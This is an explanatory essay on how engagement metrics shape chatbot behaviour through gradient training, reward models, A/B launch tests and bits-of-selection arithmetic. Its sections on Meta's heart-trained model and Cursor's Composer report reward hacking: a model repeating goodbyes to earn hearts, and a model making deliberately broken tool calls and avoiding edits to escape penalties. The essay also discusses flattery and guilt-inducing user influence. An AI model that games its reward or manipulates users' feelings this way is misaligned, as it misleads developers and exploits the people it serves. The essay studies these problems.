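# How strongly model selection and A/B tests on engagement shape chatbot behavior

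## How engagement data reaches a chatbot

The company that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude records how many messages people send, how long they stay, and whether they come back the next day. These records can change the chatbot's behavior in two ways. In gradient training, the company adjusts the weights of the underlying large language model (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) in small steps, each computed to make well-scored replies a little more likely. In selection, the company builds several finished versions, measures how people use each, and keeps the one with the best engagement figures.

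Both carry the same risk. A version can bring users back by doing their work well, by flattering them, or by making them feel guilty when they say goodbye, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish between these. Flattering users and making them feel guilty are forms of user-influencing behavior, which raises a metric by changing the user's feelings, beliefs or habits rather than by serving the user's aims.

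### From pretraining to a finished candidate

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The model has no users yet, so there is no engagement data about it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a GPT-4o update that flattered people, describes two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer gets a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines rewards from several sources. Some measure correctness or safety, while others measure whether users like the answers, and the company has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for the latter. The weight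 given to each source affects how the final model behaves.

People can't score every answer by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. User data affects the chatbot's weights most directly through this step, and Meta has published an unusually detailed example. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted more engagement but could not train on it directly, because no formula gives the effect of a tiny change in one weight on the number of days someone opens the app. Instead, it trained other models to serve as proxies for engagement. The main one was a preference model, which learned from trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. A set of smaller models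 learned from real users' behavior to predict how likely a user was to respond to a given reply in a particular way, such as by writing again within ten minutes or reacting with a heart or a thumbs-down.

These behavioral signals were noisy, and the team kept only two of them, continuing the chat and giving a thumbs-up, which it used only for rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several replies to a real user's message, a reward model scores them, and the best reply goes into the next fine-tuning set if it clears a threshold. Reinforcement learning used the annotators' preference model instead. User data still entered training through the prompts, which came from live traffic. Nie and colleagues found that prompts from the latest model's traffic produced a model with 10.6% more engagement per active user than prompts from older versions did.

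Even a user's return can become a training signal and so affect a chatbot's weights, though this requires a model of retention that is good enough to trust. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes work on Ash, a mental health support chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. An outcome model estimates from a completed dialogue how likely the user is to come back. To generate dialogues, the system samples several replies at each turn and keeps the one that a value model rates highest. The developers then distill the results into the model they deploy. Predicted return is one part of the target, and signals related to the user's welfare limit how the system may raise it.

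Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in a run. Runs with different data or reward weights produce more checkpoints. The company also writes system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and a new system prompt changes behavior without changing the model's weights. A model, its system prompt and its settings together form a policy, a rule that turns conversations into replies. The candidates are the checkpoints, prompts and variants that the company chooses from when it decides what to launch.

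### From a candidate to a launch

Most candidate models are never tested on users. At OpenAI, as of 2025, a candidate first went through offline evaluations (fixed test sets without live users), safety evaluations, and hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judged how the model felt to use. Meta's character team also gave the old and new models the same prompts and counted how often the reward models rated the new model's reply higher. The team tracked its user-signal models too when it compared versions offline, so behavioral signals entered the process a second time.

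Another Meta group, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), went further in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* and forecast the results of live tests themselves. They wanted a forecast because a live test in their program takes seven days and typically settles only a handful of the comparisons that teams want to make. They trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user starts a new session within six hours of the last one. Then they ran each candidate model through a fixed set of 4,832 conversations, scored its replies, and combined the scores with a few facts known in advance, such as whether the candidate was in a higher capability tier than the current model. In the last batch of experiments, they made firm predictions for 75 of 113 comparisons. Of these, 58 matched a statistically significant live result, and none pointed in the wrong direction.

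The tool is a little less accurate in its usual use than that record suggests. The company uses the forecast to decide which training checkpoints to test live and which system prompts to promote, and those decisions mostly compare versions from the same tier. In same-tier comparisons, only 25 of 42 firm calls matched. Even so, engagement data influences the choice before any user has seen the candidates.

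The remaining candidates go to an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to different candidates and compares their average outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their later behavior comes either from the candidates or from chance. Nie and colleagues typically gave each group 10% of traffic and read the results after a week. They used these tests to judge training methods as well as finished models. One reinforcement-learning method beat another by 1.52% on a live engagement metric, and the team switched to it. After a launch, the winner's conversations supply data for the next round of training.

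### What a test counts

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product. Meta's character team had two, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the test on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. Suppose a seven-day test has three people. One chats daily and sends 50 messages, one chats on two days and sends 10, and one never shows up. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 2/7 and 0, or about 43%. Depth, counted in messages, is 60 divided by two active users, or 30. If the second person stops coming, depth rises to 50 although nobody is chatting more, so it helps to read the two numbers together.

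Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set time, such as 28 days. It reflects business goals more closely than a message count does, but it is slow and noisy to measure. A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse, regardless of how the main metric changes.

In an invented test, a company shows its current chatbot, variant A, to 10,000 users and variant B to another 10,000. The main metric is retention at 28 days, and the guardrail is the share of users who give at least one thumbs-down.

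| | Variant A | Variant B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still active after 28 days | 4,000 (40.0%) | 4,150 (41.5%) | +1.5 points | +0.1 to +2.9 |
| Gave a thumbs-down | 200 (2.0%) | 210 (2.1%) | +0.1 points | −0.3 to +0.5 |

The interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For retention it comes from the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move the result:

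$$\sqrt{\frac{0.400 \times 0.600}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.415 \times 0.585}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0069$$

That is about 0.7 percentage points, and the interval extends about twice that far on each side. Zero lies just outside it, so by the usual convention B has won. With 1,000 users per variant and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −2.8 to +5.8 points, which includes zero, so the test would be inconclusive.

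B also passes the guardrail because the thumbs-down rate shows no clear increase, although the data don't rule out a rise of about a quarter. The company launches B. The table doesn't show why 150 more people were still using the chatbot after four weeks. B might explain things better, or it might have learned to tell people how much it enjoys their company. A guardrail catches the second possibility only if someone anticipated it and found a way to measure it.

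Companies rely on guardrails of this kind. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI justified extending its advertising pilot to more countries by citing no impact on consumer trust metrics and low rates of people dismissing ads.

### What companies say they measure and optimize

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI puts little weight on time spent or clicks as signs of success, and more on whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that less time in the product often means the product worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But in the same post, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Five months later, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI listed among its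 principles that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but that principle does not mention return visits.

A company can keep a pledge not to maximize time spent and still launch whichever candidate model brings more people back the next week. Someone who opens the app for two minutes each morning, because the chatbot has made them feel that it would miss them, adds almost nothing to time spent but a lot to retention. The two measures can also move in opposite directions when a chatbot serves people well, because finishing a job quickly shortens the session and gives them a reason to come back.

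OpenAI has published no rule that ties a launch to retention. Its account of A/B testing lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at, without saying which. But the company has commercial reasons to care about retention. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents more frequent use as a sign of deepening adoption. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that the company missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling with subscribers who left. The people who read launch tests there probably consider whether users come back.

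In September 2025, OpenAI also announced that it was buying Statsig, whose platform runs A/B tests and feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for only some users. *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI paid entirely in stock. According to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), the platform was already central to how OpenAI shipped its products, and Statsig's founder would now lead engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The purchase shows that OpenAI expected to test a lot, but it is weaker evidence about which results OpenAI counts as success.

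Meta gives the most direct account of optimizing for engagement. Nie and colleagues write that their character models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics", and report that seven of the eight versions launched to the public raised engagement. Li and colleagues, also at Meta, warn that engagement is not user welfare, since a user may return within six hours whether the assistant helped or failed them. They say their forecast should inform human reviewers but never decide a launch.

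Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why Claude will carry no advertising, warns that ads would create an incentive to optimize for time spent and how often people return, neither of which necessarily goes with being helpful. This goes further than OpenAI's principle because it recognizes return visits as a possible problem. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates helpfulness from pleasing the user and asks the model to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing. Neither document amounts to a promise about testing, since a company can refuse advertisers, train for flourishing, and still look at retention when it chooses between two checkpoints.

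There is less public evidence about Google. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, cites people who report that Gemini or ChatGPT briefly answered them with an obviously different model. The post argues that retention probably dominates launch tests across the industry, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly tied to quarterly earnings. This is mostly an inference from how software companies behave, though the post adds that OpenAI checks hourly user retention when it looks for regressions in Codex.

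The same author doubts that any of this has shaped chatbots much so far, because a yes-or-no decision on each proposed update carries at most one bit of information, while gradient training makes vast numbers of small corrections. Whether that comparison settles the matter depends on three things: how much pressure a launch process applies, counting every discarded checkpoint and prompt; which behavior it favors, since a candidate can win by being useful or by playing on its users' feelings; and how long the result lasts, since the company will replace the winning model within months.

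## Where training ends and selection begins

Developers can use the same engagement data to train a chatbot and to decide what to launch, and some methods mix the two so thoroughly that it's hard to tell which one changed the chatbot. Training and selection differ in what developers compute from a score.

In gradient training, developers start from the model's current weights, written θ, and a quantity J(θ) that they want to raise, such as the average reward of the model's replies. The gradient of J is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which J would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. A training step moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that the list indicates:

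$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. In a model with 70 billion weights, the gradient has 70 billion entries.

In selection, developers start from finished candidates, π₁ to πₖ, measure a score S for each, and keep the winner:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_i} S(\pi_i)$$

The score ranks the candidates, but it doesn't show which features of the winner helped or how to improve it. Selection also cannot produce a behavior that none of the candidates has.

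User data can drive gradient training even though nobody can write a formula for what users will do. Reinforcement learning often relies on the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

In this formula, π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives reply a in situation s, R is the reward for that reply, and E is the average over many replies. Developers only have to differentiate the model's own probabilities, which they can do exactly. The reward is just a number, and it can come from a person pressing a key.

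*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simple example from a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. Suppose the reward is 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the editor shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The new model, trained with a more complicated reward of this kind, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

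The team had considered a filter instead. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had used a small separate model to score each suggestion and had hidden those that scored below 15%. The policy gradient changes the weights that produced the bad suggestions, whereas a filter leaves the suggestion model unchanged, so the bad suggestions come back if the company removes the filter.

### Methods that mix the two

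Best-of-n sampling works much like that filter. The chatbot writes n replies, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This is selection because the chatbot's weights don't change, but it selects among replies instead of finished candidates. The chatbot, the reward model and n together form a new policy, which the company can test against the chatbot alone. A fixed n also limits how far selection can shift the chatbot's replies.

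Fine-tuning on chosen replies, as in the rejection sampling that Meta's character team uses, is gradient training, because the chosen replies are used to update the model's weights. If the reward is 1 for each reply the developers keep and 0 for each one they discard, the policy gradient is the same as the gradient for imitating the kept replies, provided that the current model generated them.

Meta's team kept user signals out of reinforcement learning because a model trained to maximize predicted thumbs-ups would learn to flatter and to be long-winded. Nie and colleagues found that people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, and often didn't give one when the model asked a useful clarifying question. Using the signal only to rank replies for fine-tuning weakens its effect, but it still influences the model's weights.

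Bandit algorithms are a form of selection. A bandit algorithm runs an A/B test while changing each variant's share of the traffic. If three system prompts each start with a third of the traffic and one of them does better, the algorithm sends more conversations to that one. Some bandit algorithms compute a gradient, but only over the traffic shares. With three prompts, only two shares can vary freely, and adjusting them can't produce a reply that the chatbot wouldn't already give under one of the three prompts.

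Automated prompt search is also selection, since the weights stay fixed, but it adds new candidates as it goes. A program writes variations on a prompt, tests them, and repeats the process with the best one. Over many rounds, it can find prompts that nobody had in mind at the start. A language model that reads the earlier results can also write variations that target particular weaknesses. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that does this for recommendation services, proposing the next strategy to test. In offline grading, its proposals scored 21% higher than those of the best standalone language model, and the developers also compared them with experts' strategies on live traffic.

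Engineers usually do this work themselves. In its live test, version 12 of Meta's character model showed almost no change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth. Nie and colleagues found that the reward model trained on user traffic had scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while the one trained on internal conversations had done so only 43.7% of the time. They concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they capped such win rates at 65% for later versions. They had also noticed a jump in emoji use, so they changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data. Version 14 then gained 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth.

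The live test showed only that version 12 was no better than its predecessor, and the engineers worked out these corrections themselves. A test result can therefore influence the next model beyond deciding between two candidates, and counting each launch as one bit of information leaves out that extra influence. But the extra influence depends on what the engineers notice and want, and they can use the same results to remove a behavior that raised engagement.

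### When evolution approximates a gradient

Evolution strategies are a form of gradient training, although they resemble selection. Developers make many copies of a network, change each copy's weights slightly at random, and score all the copies. They then move the original weights by an average of the random changes, with each change weighted by its score. This average estimates the gradient, so developers don't need to compute a derivative. Low-scoring copies also affect the update, because a change that lowered the score is evidence for moving the weights the other way. The result is a small step computed to raise a reward, whereas selection would keep the best copy and delete the rest.

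Even that cruder procedure can approximate a gradient if repeated often enough. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) proved this for a single network in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their procedure adds to each weight a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The changed network replaces the old one unless the loss (the number that training is meant to lower) has gone up. Then the procedure repeats.

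To see why this works, split a mutation into a part that runs along the slope of the loss and parts that run across it. The part along the slope, z, is equally likely to point uphill or downhill. The rule throws out the uphill mutations, so the average movement per attempt is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{0} \frac{z}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \, e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2} \, dz = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx -0.4\,\sigma$$

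The sideways parts cancel out over many runs, so on average the network moves straight downhill, as it would under gradient descent with steps of fixed length. Whitelam and colleagues also analyze a gentler rule that sometimes accepts a harmful mutation, with a probability that shrinks as the harm grows. That rule gives ordinary gradient descent plus random noise.

In a test of this result on a network with 90 weights that learned to reproduce a sine wave, single runs strayed from the gradient-descent path, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. A deeper network with 7,489 weights behaved the same way. With large enough mutations, the match with gradient descent broke down.

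The theorem requires mutations to be tiny and random. A launch process doesn't meet those conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that a long series of A/B tests is equivalent to slow gradient training. A new checkpoint may differ from the old one by an entire training run, and a new system prompt can change the tone of every reply at once. Engineers also choose these changes for a reason, so they aren't equally likely to point in every direction.

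The proof also requires a loss that depends only on the weights, so that the same network always gets the same score. A/B test scores are noisy, and the smaller the mutation, the harder its effect is to detect. In the invented retention test with 10,000 users per variant, the margin of error was about 1.4 percentage points. Shrinking it to 0.1 points would take nearly two million users per variant, and a tiny random change to the weights would probably shift retention by less than 0.1 points.

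Meta's character team also took far fewer steps, launching eight public versions in nine months, while the 90-weight simulation went through about ten million proposed mutations before its final weights were compared. Random search is less efficient in larger networks because nearly all of each mutation is perpendicular to the direction of improvement. With N weights, a mutation has a length of about σ√N, but the average progress is still only 0.4σ. For a model with 70 billion weights, the mutation is about 660,000 times as long as the average progress.

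Launch decisions can still have a strong effect on behavior. Whitelam and colleagues note that evolution with larger mutations can still learn, although it no longer follows the gradient. Gradient training has also already shaped each candidate in a launch test, so the candidates are far from random. With a single choice, a developer can adopt a large, coordinated change in behavior that random mutation would take an enormous number of steps to find.

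### Chai's choice among four replies

Chai Research runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used engagement data without training the chatbot on it. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The team had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

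The team trained separate reward models on the engagement data, often using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The data consisted of 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of what the user did next. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted both together. In the live app, GPT-J wrote four replies to each message and the reward model picked one.

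The team usually tested a reward model in two rounds. First, it compared average conversation length with and without the reward model for about twelve hours. If the reward model beat the previous best, the team ran a 30-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. For the three reward models above, the team measured both conversation length and retention in one 30-day experiment. The gains are relative to GPT-J without a reward model.

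| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The one that avoided unwanted replies barely lengthened conversations, but its retention gain was twice as large. Under the usual two-round procedure, it might never have reached the retention test. So the metric used in an early round can determine which kind of behavior survives, even if the company cares most about a metric tested later.

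Irvine and colleagues measured two side effects, computing use and delay. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6% but quadrupled the computing needed to write them. Each added second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%. The team stayed with four replies. Its metrics can't show whether the winning replies were better written or more manipulative.

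Gradient training produced the fine-tuned GPT-J and the reward models. Only the reward models learned from engagement, and they changed the chatbot's behavior by selecting among its candidate replies. The team then used A/B tests to choose among reward models. Because the reward model was separate from the fine-tuned GPT-J, the team could also use it with Pygmalion, a different fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Switching to Pygmalion lengthened conversations by 16.4%, and adding the reward model to the original chatbot lengthened them by 36.9%. Doing both lengthened them by 54.3%, close to the sum of the separate gains.

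Chai Research has called this pipeline reinforcement learning from human feedback, although no reinforcement learning changed the chatbot's weights in these experiments. The gains came from choosing among four candidate replies. This is a small intervention compared with billions of weight corrections, but the system repeated it for every message, whereas a launch test is used to make one choice for all users.

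Companies can also run launch tests much more often. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, reports that Chai later built a platform for crowdsourced models, cut its test cycles from three or four weeks to three or four hours, and deployed more than 100 models a week. A four-hour test can't measure 30-day retention, so these faster tests must use a measure that is available sooner.

### Meta's training on predicted hearts

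In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, directly on a user signal. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one, but people who gave hearts at a higher rate on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. A rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This correlation across users doesn't show that getting someone to give more hearts would make them more likely to return.

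The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. It then used this model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the Llama model wrote four replies, and the update used the highest-scoring one. Chai also chose the best of four replies, but didn't use the choice to update the model's weights. Training ran for roughly 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128, or more than a million examples.

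The three variants differed only in how much weight the hearts received. The live test gave each variant at least a million prompts.

| Variant | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Replies from both trained variants contained roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. Safety scores also fell somewhat.

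The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that raises its reward but isn't what the developers wanted. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training made farewells more common, and the aggressive variant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Nie and colleagues saw the same bias in thumbs-ups. Training on hearts, a proxy for engagement, may even have reduced engagement, since it taught the model to end conversations.

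Gradient training created these habits, and selection began when the team compared the three variants. A company that launched whichever model got the most hearts would have picked the aggressive one. Han and colleagues thought the moderate one struck a better balance, so the same A/B test could have led to the launch of either model, depending on the launch rule.

They also propose using the hearts model itself for selection. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the live change in hearts. A company could therefore block any version that scores worse, while also checking helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But the team hadn't directly trained those ten versions to earn hearts. If a company trains a model against a reward model and then uses the same reward model to approve the launch, the check will tend to miss whatever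 errors the training exploited.

### Models that update from live use

Some systems now move between training and selection within a single day. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the shopping site Taobao and is updated daily by reinforcement learning on users' clicks. In a ten-day A/B test, the daily updates raised the click rate. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a similar research framework for personal AI agents, which extracts rewards from users' replies, corrections and repeated requests while the agent is in use. *Position* (2026) argues that this should be normal practice, because deployed systems waste feedback they already receive if people must decide when and how to update them.

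Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is the clearest commercial example. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then evaluates the new checkpoint and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The update is training and the final check is selection, though the check uses offline tests instead of engagement. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

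Live training also produced reward hacking. The team at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, for instance when trying to read a file. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it avoided a penalty that way. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

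Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and react when they can't. That is plausible for programmers, whose code either works or doesn't. Users' reactions offer less protection when people come to a chatbot for company, since someone who enjoys flattery may never complain.

Composer's fast cycle also depends on fast feedback, which currently arrives within an hour of an edit. The team expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

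## How many bits a launch process applies

The forum post on A/B testing and retention plays down the effect of launch tests because each decision carries at most one bit. But the effect also depends on how many bits each process applies and how much one bit can change a chatbot's behavior.

### Counting the bits in a choice

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how strongly a process steers toward some outcomes over others. He ranks all possible outcomes by some preference and finds the share that are at least as good as the one that happened. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. A share of one in a thousand is about ten bits, and each further bit halves the share.

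The possible outcomes of a launch decision are the finished candidates, ranked by their score on the engagement metric. If a company tests n candidates and launches the best, only one in n scores as well as the winner, so the choice applies log₂ n bits of selection. Choosing the better of two applies one bit, and choosing the best of eight applies three. Ten bits would require 1,024 candidates, far more than most companies could test on users at once.

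Some companies use a pass/fail gate instead. If a share q of candidates passes, the gate applies −log₂ q bits of selection, or 2.3 bits at a pass rate of 20%.

This looks like a violation of the forum post's one-bit limit, but the limit applies to an average. A pass is surprising when only one candidate in five passes, and it represents 2.3 bits. A failure is what everyone expected, and it represents only −log₂ 0.8, or 0.3 bits. Weighted by how often each happens, a verdict carries

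$$0.2 \times 2.32 + 0.8 \times 0.32 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

This average is the entropy of the decision. For a yes-or-no decision, it peaks at one bit, when both answers are equally likely, so the post is right about a decision on a single proposal. But a company that rejects four proposals for each one it launches applies 2.3 bits to every model that reaches its users.

All these figures depend on which outcomes count as possible. Compared with all possible settings of the weights, any working chatbot represents an enormous number of bits, nearly all from training, because random weights would almost never produce a fluent sentence. Bits of selection measure only the last step, the choice among finished candidates.

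Bits also don't measure difficulty in general. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two ways to fill a file with ten million ones and zeros. If all the digits must be the same, only two files qualify, which makes 9,999,999 bits of optimization, although a few lines of code can do it. If the file must play as a pleasant song, the task is much harder, but far more files qualify, so the bit count is lower. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for somebody who could only submit random files and learn whether they passed. A launch test is similar, since it returns a score but doesn't show how to improve the chatbot. Bits are therefore a fair measure of the work that selection has to do. They fit gradient training less well, because developers can compute which way to move the weights and don't have to find a rare outcome by chance.

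### Why the best of eight is three bits or 1.74

The count log₂ n describes one choice among known candidates. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, describes how far a company's launch process shifts the models it releases from the models its engineers typically produce. It gives a smaller number than log₂ n.

To derive it, describe each candidate by the share u of all possible candidates that it beats. A candidate picked at random is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. The best of n falls below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, which is low near 0 and high near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, taken over the winners:

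$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last integral equals −1/n, which gives the final term. The result is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 8, the formula gives 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits.

The KL divergence would be the full three bits if every winner came from the top eighth of everything the engineers could have produced. But in about 34% of cases, or (7/8)⁸, all eight candidates fall below the top eighth, and the company launches the best of those. The two measures never differ by more than one nat, so the difference matters less as n grows.

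Researchers mostly use this formula for best-of-n sampling of replies, and many papers treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has a higher reward. With n = 8, sampling returns the worse output once in 256 times, so the true divergence is 0.96 bits, compared with 1.74 from the formula. The formula keeps growing with n, but the true divergence can never exceed one bit, because selection can at most double the frequency of an output that already appears half the time.

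Beirami and colleagues also show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, which is 112δ for n = 8. This error is usually small for long replies, since a model rarely writes the same 200 words twice.

Launch candidates may differ little from each other. Eight checkpoints from the same training run, for example, can be near copies. If the engineers' methods produce only two kinds of model, equally often, then choosing the best of eight shifts the distribution of launched models by less than one bit, and so does choosing the best of 800. A company that wants stronger selection needs more varied candidates.

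### How many candidates companies have

Companies seldom publish n. The best outside count comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test private variants and publish only their best score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

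Choosing the best of 27 applies 4.8 bits, and choosing the best of 10 applies 3.3. The KL formula gives at most 3.4 and 2.0. The figures 27 and 10 are the clearest real values of n for chatbots, but they come from votes on replies, and a reply that wins a vote doesn't necessarily bring anyone back the next week. The site also didn't require the version on its leaderboard to match the one the company sold. So the 27 variants show how many candidates a large developer can prepare at once, but not how many competed for the launch itself.

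Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the rival developer Cohere, add that companies very commonly end up with several final variants that are similar in overall quality but better at different tasks. A clear lead on a leaderboard can then settle the choice, and so could a clear lead in retention.

The longest records of pass rates come from ordinary web products. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of how often a tested change improved the main metric. The last two columns below show the results of the formulas for a pass and for an average verdict.

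| Organization | Tests that succeeded | Bits per success | Average bits per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 1.6 | 0.91 |
| Bing | 15% | 2.7 | 0.61 |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 3.6 | 0.40 |

The success rates are rough because the companies count differently and some figures date from before 2010. Some of the successes are flukes caused by noise, which lowers the bit counts further.

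Meta's character models did far better than any of these, succeeding in seven of eight public launches. A test that seven in eight candidates pass applies only 0.19 bits of selection to each one that passes, so the final live tests added very little selection. Yet Nie and colleagues report gains in depth of up to 19.4%. Most of that improvement must have come earlier, when the team trained the models and discarded weaker checkpoints offline.

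*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 experiments by Airbnb's search team over a year and a half raised the share of visitors who book by 6% in total, and that the average successful experiment added 0.3%. A success rate of 8% would mean about 20 successes, which at 0.3% each add up to the 6% total. At that rate, the 250 success-or-failure results carried about 100 bits of information.

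About 100 bits of selection produced a 6% gain at Airbnb, while eight verdicts worth about four bits accompanied much larger gains at Meta. The metrics differ, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in gains is hard to explain by the number of bits. Airbnb was choosing among small changes to a mature product, and Meta among whole new models.

### Adding up a year of launches

Suppose a company launches six new versions of its chatbot in a year and picks each from eight candidates by retention. Each launch applies three bits, so the six launches apply 18. The company has in effect picked one of 8⁶, or 262,144, possible sequences of launches. The KL formula gives a total of at most 10.4 bits.

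The sum is correct only if the choices are independent. Each launch needs fresh candidates, and the value of each choice must not depend on the earlier ones. If the January and June candidates both differ mainly in how warm they sound, June's choice may only repeat January's or reverse it. Changes can also interact, as when OpenAI combined adjustments that had each looked good and the resulting model flattered users. All six choices must also select for the same thing. If the company chooses based on retention in January and running costs in June, only January's three bits count toward retention.

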